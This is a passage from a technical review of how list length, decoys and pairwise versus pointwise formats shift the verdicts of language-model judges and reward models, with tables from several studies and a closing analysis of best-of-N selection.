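| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| The simulator's true reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No value of K was best on every task. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, with standard errors as high as 22 percentage points. The largest gap between the two ways of using a ranking was on the button task with K = 5, where the success rate was 26% with Plackett-Luce and 7% with pairs. Even this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.405).

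Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive on each task. This standard favours rankings, because it compares the best of three ranking sizes with a single result for pairs. On the drawer task, the best Plackett-Luce result was still slightly below the result for pairs.

The rankings also provided more comparisons. Every method made four queries per round of training, but four rankings of five images contain 40 pairwise comparisons, compared with four for the pairwise method. The extra information made no clear difference, which is a little surprising, although pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team cut the queries to one ranking of three images per round on the drawer task, success fell to about 50%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

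A single judge rated every image on one criterion, so there were no differences in taste between judges that could make similar images split the vote. The format shouldn't change the reward under roughly these conditions, so a large effect of K would have been unexpected. Task success is also an indirect measure, since two reward models can disagree about many images and still train the arm to open a drawer.

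Katkuri and colleagues also describe earlier theoretical work that does not clearly favor either longer rankings or pairs. Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett-Luce model if the developer selects informative responses to compare, but splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in their experiments. Xu and Kankanhalli found that when preferences are almost certain, small changes in one comparison have large effects on others under both the pairwise and Plackett-Luce models. They proved that Plackett-Luce is the less sensitive of the two.

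In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on lists of varying length, each containing images made for the same prompt. An existing reward model, PickScore, scored the images. On most measures, their method outperformed several generators trained on pairs or individual ratings. But it also used the size of the score differences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer lists.

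Their comparison of different versions of the method is more informative. The figures are average scores on a standard set of prompts, given by ImageReward, a reward model they didn't use for training.

| Information kept from each list | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 0.17 |
| Order only, with equal spacing | 0.58 |
| Winner only | 0.78 |
| All the scores | 0.81 |

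Knowing only the winner preserved about 95% of the improvement, whereas it reversed the result in the Oppenheimer example, where the winners came from annotators who disagreed. Here, a single reward model picked every winner. Near-copies could still reduce how often each of them came first, but there was no majority preference for this to overturn.

The rest of the list still affects how strongly training pushes on each image. The method converts the scores into multinomial logit shares, subtracts the share each image would have if all were equal, and multiplies by the length of the list. The earlier responses A and B, with rewards of 0.405 and 0, have training targets of 0.1 and −0.1, in units set by the strength of the regularisation. If C joins the list with the same reward as A, A's target falls to 0.0625 and B's to −0.125. The order is unchanged, but the same response gets a different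 target depending on which other responses are in the list, much as in GRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the regularisation to the length of the list, which would change the overall scale but not the relative effect on A and B.

Neither study tests a learned reward on choices from sets of a different size than it was trained on. Xu and colleagues did, training on sets of four and testing on pairs. Little or no work with text seems to have trained on pairs and then tested whether the rewards predict what people choose from four or more responses. This direction matters most in practice because most preference data are pairwise.

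The number of responses used in training also matters for joint judges, which score several responses together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes one that reads N responses in one sequence and scores them all in a single pass, which saves computation and lets the model compare them. The model processes each response with the earlier ones as context, but not the later ones. If it were trained only on pairs, it would never have scored a response with two others before it. Its scores for the third and later positions would then depend entirely on how well it generalised, even if every labeller agreed and no two responses were alike.

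## Tests that add options to a trained model's list

A developer can test a trained joint judge by keeping two options fixed, changing the rest of the list, and checking whether the relative odds of those two change. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran this test in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements.

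All three datasets tested text classification. In two of them, Jev had to match a customer's request to one of a fixed set of purposes (77 in one dataset and 150 in the other), and in the third it had to identify the topic of a news article. Jev never judged a written response, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. It reads its options together, as a joint judge does, and the category that best fits the text corresponds to the best response. The paper is a preprint from a private firm, AltSlate Labs, and covers one version of one model. The language model Claude helped with the design, analysis and drafting, and a separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main results.

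### Separating a shift from noise

For each text, A is the correct category and B is the wrong category that Jev rated highest in a preliminary run with the full list. The measure is the log-odds of A against B:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(A) + 0.005}{P(B) + 0.005}.$$

The small constant is there because Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01 and often returns zero. If adding an option C changes L, the odds have shifted, which violates IIA. L is measured in nats, so A's lead of 0.405 over B in the earlier reward example is 0.405 nats. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 of 2,500 texts for which A and B each had a probability of at least 5% in the preliminary run.

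L can also change with the order of the options, so Rajput and colleagues averaged each measurement over two lists, one with A before B and one with B before A. They tested all six orders of A, B and C, and based their main results on the orders with C last.

Noise is harder to remove. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so L would change a little even if C had no effect. These changes would cancel in an average, but so would real shifts that favour A on some texts and B on others. Squaring the shifts prevents the real ones from cancelling, but it also makes the noise add up. Rajput and colleagues solved this by measuring every list twice:

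1. If the true shift is δ and the noise in the two lists has variances $s_2^2$ and $s_3^2$, the squared change in L averages $\delta^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2$.
2. Two measurements of the same list differ only by noise. Their squared difference, $n^2$, averages twice the variance for that list.
3. Subtracting half of both squared differences therefore leaves δ² on average:

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}.$$

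The typical shift is the square root of the average y.

### One added option

The table shows the effect of adding one option. All figures come from the banking dataset except the average shift, which also includes the other set of customer requests.

| Added option | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift toward A | Top choice changed | Probability given to the added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
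| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | +0.05 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20 | +0.03 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

Across the two sets of customer requests, the typical shift ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with noise of about 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by 1.7. When Jev received the same list twice, the top choice changed on only 1% of texts.

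Even an unrelated option that received almost no probability changed the odds between A and B. The typical shift was much larger than the average shift, where opposite shifts cancel out, so the same kind of option helped A on some texts and B on others. A developer couldn't fix this by applying one correction to every text.

An option similar to B took probability mainly from B, which is the similarity effect. The attraction effect would have shifted the odds toward B, and Rajput and colleagues rejected it. The decoy beer in Huber and colleagues' classic test was plainly worse than one competitor, but a category name that resembles B isn't measurably worse than B. The result therefore leaves open how Jev would respond to a dominated option, which Rajput and colleagues list as future work.

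The shifts were larger when the added option came first in the list, at +0.18 for an option similar to B and +0.57 for the paraphrase. Replacing the category names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the original wording into a description did not make them smaller.

### Copying the wrong answer

The paraphrase of B can distinguish between two theories of choice. Under Luce's rule, adding an exact copy of B leaves the odds of A to B unchanged but halves the odds of A against B and the copy together, because the copy is as strong as B. This lowers the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

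Elimination by aspects predicts the reverse. A keeps its share while B and its copy evenly split B's original share, so A's odds against B alone double and its odds against the two together stay the same.

| | A | B | Copy of B | Shift against B alone | Shift against B and copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the copy | 65.6% | 34.4% | – | – | – |
| Luce's rule | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0 | −0.69 |
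| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% | +0.37 | −0.11 |

Jev's result lies between the two predictions. A kept nearly all its probability, as in elimination by aspects, but the copy received only about a third of the probability it shared with B. The copy was a paraphrase, so some of this imbalance may be because B's wording fit the text better. On a quarter of the texts, the copy scored higher than B.

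Rajput and colleagues copied only the wrong answer. Copying the favourite could do more harm, as in the earlier example where a rewording of A let B come first. A judge that treats near-copies as a single option therefore protects a good response from copies of its rivals, but copies of the good response may still split its support.

### Up to 255 options

In another experiment, A and B stayed at the top of the list while the number of options grew to 255. The added options came either from unrelated subjects or from the same dataset. When the dataset ran out, unrelated options filled the remaining places.

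| Number of options | Typical shift, unrelated additions | Typical shift, same dataset | Accuracy, unrelated additions | Accuracy, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift kept growing as the list doubled, reaching about 1 nat. A shift of that size turns a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. Accuracy fell much less because most texts had a clear winner that still ranked first after the shift. So the number of options matters more to a developer who accepts answers above a fixed probability than to one who only uses the top choice.

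The length of the call doesn't seem to be responsible. When Rajput and colleagues kept the list at A and B but added up to 128 separate yes/no questions to the call, A's average probability changed by less than 0.0006. The most likely explanation is that Jev's score for each option depends on the other options in the list, though the researchers observed only Jev's outputs.

### Scoring each option separately

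Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two smaller baseline models. Kev-4B is a pointwise scorer that converts its scores into shares. The other baseline is a prompt readout: the researchers gave the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base the whole list in its prompt and read off the probability that each option's name would come next. Accuracy is lower in this table than in the last one because this table covers only texts on which both A and B had received at least 5%.

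| Model | Typical shift from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | With 255, unrelated additions | With 255, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.56 | 72.9% | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| Prompt readout | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% | 51.0% |

The pointwise scorer's odds barely moved, but its accuracy fell fastest. Accuracy falls only when an added option outscores the correct one, which is more likely with 253 additions even if each option's score stays fixed. Rajput and colleagues attribute the drop to the share of probability that each added option takes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because dividing up the probability doesn't change which option scores highest.

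Jev may do better because seeing the whole list helps it dismiss irrelevant options. But the models also differ in their training, and the texts were chosen because they were difficult for Jev, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of reading options together.

Rajput and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having Jev both choose from a list and answer a separate yes/no question about each option. In the yes/no version, they took the option with the highest probability of "yes". The ratio between two options' scores then changed by less than 0.02 nats whatever else was on the list, but accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when Jev chose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% with yes/no questions and 85% with the list. Ties explain little of the gap, since counting every tie as correct still left accuracy at 78.5%.

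Rajput and colleagues recommend the list for choosing an answer and the yes/no questions for scores that must be comparable between lists. A developer who uses the same judge to pick the best response and to record how good it was might need both methods.

### The same test on other models

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), a team at Intel, repeated the test on Laya, an open model. They kept the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option in the list and added others one at a time. With each doubling of the list, the gap between the two grew in the correct option's favour by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version the team had trained further.

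These figures aren't directly comparable with Jev's, because they describe raw scores before Laya converts them to probabilities. The further-trained version first divides the scores by 5, so 2.07 becomes about 0.41. The released version divides by a number that depends on the length of the list, so the odds would change with the length even if the raw scores were fixed. A raw gap of 1 produces odds of 1.7 to 1 with two options and 7.4 to 1 with twelve. A developer who tests a judge's reported probabilities should check for such a rule before attributing changes in the odds to the model.

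Khan and colleagues also compared the correct option with each wrong option in a separate pair. The share of cases in which the correct option won every pair was within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's accuracy on the longest list in each set of questions. But probabilities calculated from the pairs were off by 9 to 23 points on average. As with Jev, the choice of winner was more stable than its probability. The test used synthetic texts that a language model had labelled, so the exact figures may not hold for other material.

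Chatbots show similar shifts. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investments described by their expected return and risk, then added a third that was worse than both. They converted the change in log-odds, D, into an index equal to $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, which is 1 when the odds don't change. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a shift of roughly 2.7 nats) to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (roughly 0.16 nats). Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50 (about 1.1 nats).

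That ranking partly reflects how decisive the models are. An extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma 4's log-odds by about 1.5 nats, but Llama's by only 0.04. Gemma's shift is therefore equivalent to about 2 percentage points of return and Llama's to about 4, which reverses their order. Noise may also have lowered the scores of models such as Claude, whose probabilities were estimated from repeated answers, because the index doesn't correct for noise as the Jev study does.

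Buchanan and Foster found that the models never preferred a plainly worse investment and rarely ranked investments in a cycle. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not, so an added option changes the choice mainly when the original two are nearly tied. This matters for reward models because many preference pairs are close.

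Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With every answer available, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the rarely chosen "not at all important" might change these to 75% and 15%, lowering the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1.

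### Decoys among job candidates

None of these tests added an option that was worse than one of the original two but not the other. Earlier experiments on language models did. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire someone for one of six jobs. For a nurse, the candidates' experience was as follows:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
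|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt gave both skills equal importance. The decoy was worse than the target on both, but had more patient care experience than the competitor. Valkanova and Yordanov compared how often each model chose the target with and without the decoy, averaging over every order of the candidates.

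The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of them. This violates regularity as well as IIA, because the target's own share rose. The order of the candidates also mattered a lot. For the nurse's job, with the candidates in one particular order, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy.

Valkanova and Yordanov then varied the decoy's qualifications across the possible range. A decoy that was worse than only one of the two candidates, the target or the competitor, helped that candidate, while a decoy that was worse than both had little effect. A detailed warning about decoys made no significant difference overall, but it reduced or reversed GPT-4's bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

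A year earlier, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested decoys with products such as phones and cars. Adding a decoy raised the share of GPT-4's choices that went to the target by 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product. When the target was the cheaper one, the increase was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

There is little more recent evidence on dominated options. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) had language models play travellers choosing between two toll roads. When the researchers added a third road that was worse than one of the original two, few travellers took it, but more took the better road of that pair. The paper calls this a proof of concept. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the hiring experiment on the leading models of 2026.

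### When attraction appears

The comparisons that each added option allowed a model to make help explain the conflicting results. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) offers a theory in which a decoy works by changing how the options rank on each attribute, even if the attributes that matter stay the same.

Suppose each job candidate earns a point for every rival they beat on a skill, with clinical decision-making weighted at 60% and patient care at 40%. Without the decoy, the competitor beats the target by 0.6 to 0.4. With the decoy, the target beats one candidate on clinical decision-making and two on patient care, scoring 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The competitor beats two on clinical decision-making and none on patient care, scoring 1.2, so the target now wins even though the weights haven't changed.

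If the decoy were worse than both candidates on both skills, both candidates would gain one point and the competitor would stay ahead. This fits the weak effect of such decoys in the hiring experiment. It also means Buchanan and Foster's third investment, which was worse than the other two, didn't test attraction. Jev's category names can't be ranked on separate attributes, so a similar name could compete with B, but there was no obvious way it could make B look better.

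Ranks don't fully explain when decoys work. For the mechanical engineer's job, the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience with design software, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years. The decoy should have helped the target here too, but it had no significant effect on GPT-4's choices. It had a significant effect when Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy a PhD as well, perhaps because the target and decoy then differed only in experience. With GPT-3.5, decoys worked only when they were the same gender as the target. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) includes this in its theory by assuming that the target's dominance over the decoy has to be salient, much as Huber and colleagues argued about people.

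A test can also miss the effect when something other than the decoy already determines a model's choices. Itzhak and colleagues found that Flan-T5, an open model from Google, chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. The original GPT-3 model nearly always chose whichever option came last. If every order is equally common, a model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. The target's share therefore falls by about 17 percentage points whatever the decoy is, close to the falls of 15 and 17 points that Itzhak and colleagues measured.

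A judge that sees accuracy and clarity scores alongside each written response would be in much the same position as the recruiter. It might be more susceptible to decoys than a judge that sees only the text.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a design that applies directly to written responses. A language model ranks responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the researchers count how often the order of A and B reverses. This count would miss shifts too small to reverse the order. Some reversals could also be noise, so the researchers would need to compare the count with how often A and B reverse when the model ranks the same three responses twice.

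## The same responses judged singly, in pairs and in lists

A judge that reads one response at a time has a comparison set of one. Adding a second response makes the set larger and may change how much each attribute counts, as it did when people saw Hsee's two music dictionaries side by side. A developer can test a language model for this effect by giving it the same two responses in two formats. In the first, the model scores each response separately and the higher score wins. In the second, it reads both and picks a winner.

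### Rewriting the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* ran this test with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. The judges first compared existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions for chatbots. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote each losing answer in a different style, with instructions not to change its facts. The paper counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

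| Style added to the losing answer | Flips when scored separately | Flips when compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy and complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Polite and flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first position can't explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that comparing two responses directly amplifies small differences in tone or style that have little effect when each response is scored separately.

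Three such different styles produced almost the same flip rate, though, which is a little suspicious. Weaker models such as Alpaca-13B had written many of the original answers, so o3-mini may have improved them in other ways when it rewrote them. A neutral rewrite would have shown how much this mattered.

A flip rate also doesn't directly measure an attribute's weight. Suppose rewriting an answer in an assertive tone adds half a point in both formats, raising it from 4.9 to 5.4 when its rival is at 5.3. A judge comparing the two answers would change its verdict, but a judge giving whole-number scores would give both a 5 before and after the rewrite, which wouldn't count as a flip.

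A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the format changes how much weight judges give to tone relative to correctness. Each of its 400 prompts contained three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs, and the judges had to consider only these. One response followed all three, while the other broke at least one and had an assertive tone. In pairs, the two larger judges chose the correct response much less often than when the worse one had a neutral tone, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. When they scored the responses separately, their accuracy hardly changed with tone. The same tone could therefore outweigh the same broken instruction in pairs but not in separate scoring.

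When both responses followed every instruction, judges scoring them singly gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time, but judges comparing them in pairs called a tie only 2–7% of the time. The scale may explain part of this gap, because a response that follows every instruction probably scores near the maximum, which leaves little room for an assertive tone to raise its score.

### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

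Comparing responses directly can also make a judge more accurate. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on responses shown singly and in pairs. The misleading pairs came from LLMBar-Adversarial, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The ordinary pairs came from the chat section of RewardBench, a collection of responses with known preferences. The responses in each pair differ in quality, so the results are accuracies, and guessing would score 50%.

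| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Every judge did worse on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones when it compared the two responses directly. Jeong and colleagues liken this to a job interview in which a fluent speaker beats a better engineer because fluency is easy to compare. If both candidates speak equally well, seeing them together helps the interviewer notice who is the better engineer.

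The judge's explanations suggest that it often identifies a response's flaw but gives it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts on the misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write an analysis of each response separately before comparing the two. One prompt asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. At first, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred a list of many applications to a description of a robot vacuum cleaner. After analysing them separately, it wrote that the list wasn't a single example and chose the vacuum cleaner. PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

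GPT-4o had little room to improve, because direct comparison lowered its score by only 2 points, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The problem may therefore shrink as judges improve, though all of these models are now old.

### When scores and verdicts disagree

If the weights change with the format, a judge's scores should sometimes contradict its verdicts on pairs. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on about 10,800 pairs of answers. Judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders produced different verdicts, the researchers recorded a tie.

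Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its verdicts on 23% of pairs, and GPT-4o's did on 28%. These figures use a broad definition of conflict, which includes pairs where the answers had the same score but one won the comparison, and pairs where the scores differed but the comparison was a tie.

A five-point scale makes ties common. In one of the paper's examples, a judge assigns 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The most likely score is 3, the same as if it had assigned 100% to a score of 3.

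Wang and colleagues therefore average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 3.38 in this example. They also have the judge use a 100-point scale and convert the result back. For pairs, they add up each outcome's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives A 50%, B 30% and a tie 20% when A comes first, and A 35%, B 45% and a tie 20% when B comes first. The original method records a tie because A wins in one order and B in the other. The new method declares A the winner because A's probabilities add up to 85 points and B's to 75.

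| Judge | Conflicts between scores and verdicts, original method | With the remedy | Sets of four answers with inconsistent verdicts, original method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 29% | 32% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 23% | 12% | 3% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging the scores reduced conflicts from 23% to 17%, so the coarse scale caused a good part of them. The remaining 15% is an upper limit on true reversals, since it may still include paired ties.

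If changing weights caused the conflicts, asking about one attribute at a time should reduce them, because there would be nothing to trade off. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked separately about factuality, coherence and helpfulness, and Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts averaged 52%, or 41% with the remedy. This suggests that many conflicts have some other cause. The test isn't clean, though, because the questions were different and two answers may often be equally factual, which makes ties more likely.

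Random variation may explain some of the differences between formats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts differed from its most common verdict. The median was 4–6%, but more than 20% of verdicts differed for 28% of the pairs. The two responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on a typical pair would probably be more stable.

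The order of the responses also varied at random between repeats, so the 13.6% combines noise with order effects. A judge that always chose the first response would have changed its verdict between repeats about half the time, even with no randomness in how it judged. Separating noise from order effects requires repeated verdicts in each order.

Yagubyan also found that the judges often picked a clear winner when their average scores for the two responses were nearly the same. The scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. Direct comparison may have exaggerated a trivial difference, as Yagubyan argues, but the scale also had little room to show a real difference because both sets of responses averaged more than 9 points.

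### Verdicts that form a cycle

Paired verdicts can also contradict each other. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of fixed scores can reproduce all three verdicts. Each verdict requires the winner's score to be higher than the loser's, but the three differences always cancel out:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

so they can't all be positive. The same is true of probabilities. If each response beats the next 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405 for each pair and add up to 1.22, whereas under Bradley-Terry they must add up to zero.

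A judge can produce such a cycle if its weights on attributes change from pair to pair. For example, it might consider only the attribute on which the two responses differ most, as in Bower and Balzano's model of human comparisons.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Response A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on tone. A pointwise scorer that weights the attributes equally would give each response 3 points.

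But a cycle in a single round of verdicts doesn't prove that this has happened. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, a quarter of rounds will produce a cycle. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdicts differ reduces this to about 3%. Only a cycle that persists over repeated verdicts rules out fixed scores.

Inconsistencies that involve ties are easier to reconcile with fixed scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the judge notices only differences above 0.5. It will call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) attributes 85–90% of the inconsistencies in *TrustJudge* to ties. That is why adding up the probabilities, which breaks most of the ties, helped so much.

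The rate of inconsistency also depends on how many answers the researchers group together. Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts were inconsistent in 7% of sets of four answers and 15% of sets of five. The judge only ever saw two answers at a time, but larger sets contain more triples in which its verdicts can conflict. A set of four has 4 triples and a set of five has 10. If just under 2% of triples were inconsistent, independently of each other, about 7% of sets of four and 17% of sets of five would contain an inconsistency.

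Brocai and Becker had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. None of the judges produced a measurable share of strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Triples with two ties and one winner were much more common, at 4–29%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports inconsistent verdicts in 8–11% of cases for two Llama 3 judges comparing chatbot responses, but its definition would also include cases where A and C tie. Persistent strict cycles therefore look rare, although chatbot responses differ in more ways than texts compared on readability alone.

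Brocai and Becker argue that most inconsistency is fairly harmless because it occurs between texts of similar quality. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini made the same choice in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B changed its choice in 78% of all pairs when the order was reversed, nearly always choosing the first text. Yet its overall ranking correlated with the teachers' about as well (0.68) as that of GPT-5.4 nano (0.69), which changed its choice in only 22% of pairs. This is reassuring for ranking a wide range of texts, but less so for picking the best of several good ones.

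### Turning paired verdicts into fixed scores

Direct comparison probably helps and misleads judges for the same reason. When two responses share most of their content, the verdict depends on the remaining differences, whether a missing fact or a confident tone. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image editing, where two edited images may both follow the instruction and receive similar high scores, although one blends into the scene more realistically. Comparing the images would reveal this, so the paper uses paired preferences to train a model that then scores images separately.

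Such training could also teach a reward model the extra weight that style gets in comparisons. Scoring responses separately would then not remove that weight, because it would already be part of each score. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this concern on RM-Bench, whose hard items set a short correct response against a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a pointwise reward model, was right on 89% of the easy items but only 53% of the hard ones. The five other pointwise reward models in the paper scored between 35% and 56% on the hard items. Reward models of this kind learn from chosen and rejected responses, but it isn't clear whether their labellers gave style more weight because they saw the responses in pairs, or would have valued it anyway.

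Training on pairs can exaggerate small differences too. When Bai and colleagues rewarded their model with a formula like Bradley-Terry's, the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, even after the model ranked them correctly. Because a wider gap always increased the reward, a slight preference could become a large difference in score. Their alternative gives the same reward for any gap above a set margin.

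### Scoring a whole list in one call

RewardAnything judges responses jointly. It takes a prompt, a list of responses and a written principle, such as a preference for plain language. In a single call, it writes out its reasoning, scores every response and ranks them all. On the hard RM-Bench items, it was right 84% of the time when given a principle that put accuracy above style. So a joint judge doesn't have to give too much weight to style, at least when it has learned to follow explicit criteria.

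Yu and colleagues trained their model on about 4,000 ranked lists. On new lists, it put 81.9% of pairs in the right order. When they converted the training lists into pairs and trained on those instead, accuracy fell to 73.2%, barely above the 71.3% of the model they started from. The test lists contained eight or nine responses on average, so part of the drop may come from training on two responses and testing on many.

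We can't tell from these accuracies whether a response keeps the same score when the other responses in the list change. A judge could rank every list correctly and still give the same answer a 5 among weak responses and a 3 among strong ones. RewardAnything's training gives some reason to expect such shifts. Its reference scores came from language models that had each read the whole list, so those scores may already reflect the other responses. Part of the training reward also depends on how closely the average and spread of a list's scores match those of the reference scores.

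*Pairwise or Pointwise?* provides more direct evidence, though about rankings rather than scores. In its list test, two Llama 3 judges ranked A and B alongside a third response, then again alongside a different third response.

| Judge | Order of A and B reversed, third response listed last | Order of A and B reversed, third response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

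The effect was larger when the changed response came first, as it was for Jev, though some of these reversals may be noise.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a strong response in the list lowers every other score by the same amount, the order of those other responses doesn't change, and neither do the differences between their training signals in the simple version of GRPO described earlier. But the shift would affect a developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score or compares scores from different lists. A reversal of A and B would affect all of these uses.

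## Benchmarks of picking the best of many responses

Best-of-N selection can go wrong even when a model never reverses the order of two responses. A pointwise scorer satisfies IIA exactly but can still pick worse responses as N grows, because the highest-scoring response is often one the model has overrated. Testing whether the odds of A to B change as options are added would not reveal this problem. Most benchmarks might also miss it, because they test reward models on pairs.

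### How selection favours errors

Suppose the quality of a language model's responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, which gives the score a correlation of ρ = 0.71 with quality. The probability that the score puts two random responses in the right order is

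$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{180^\circ}.$$

At ρ = 0.71, the reward model is right on 75% of pairs, because the arcsine of 0.71 is 45°. The average quality of its pick from N responses is ρ times that of the true best, so it gains 71% of the attainable improvement at every N.

| N | Chance of picking the best response | Average quality of the pick | Average quality if 1% of scores are wildly wrong |
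|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 37% | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 26% | 1.66 | 0.87 |

With normal errors, the model finds the single best response less often as the number of responses (N) grows, because a larger set has more responses close to the best one in quality. The quality of its picks still keeps improving, so lower accuracy on larger sets is not evidence that a reward model has become unstable. The error in the winning score also grows with N. At N = 64, the pick's score overstates its quality by 1.66 on average. This doesn't matter for choosing a response, but it would mislead a developer who used the score to estimate how good the response is.

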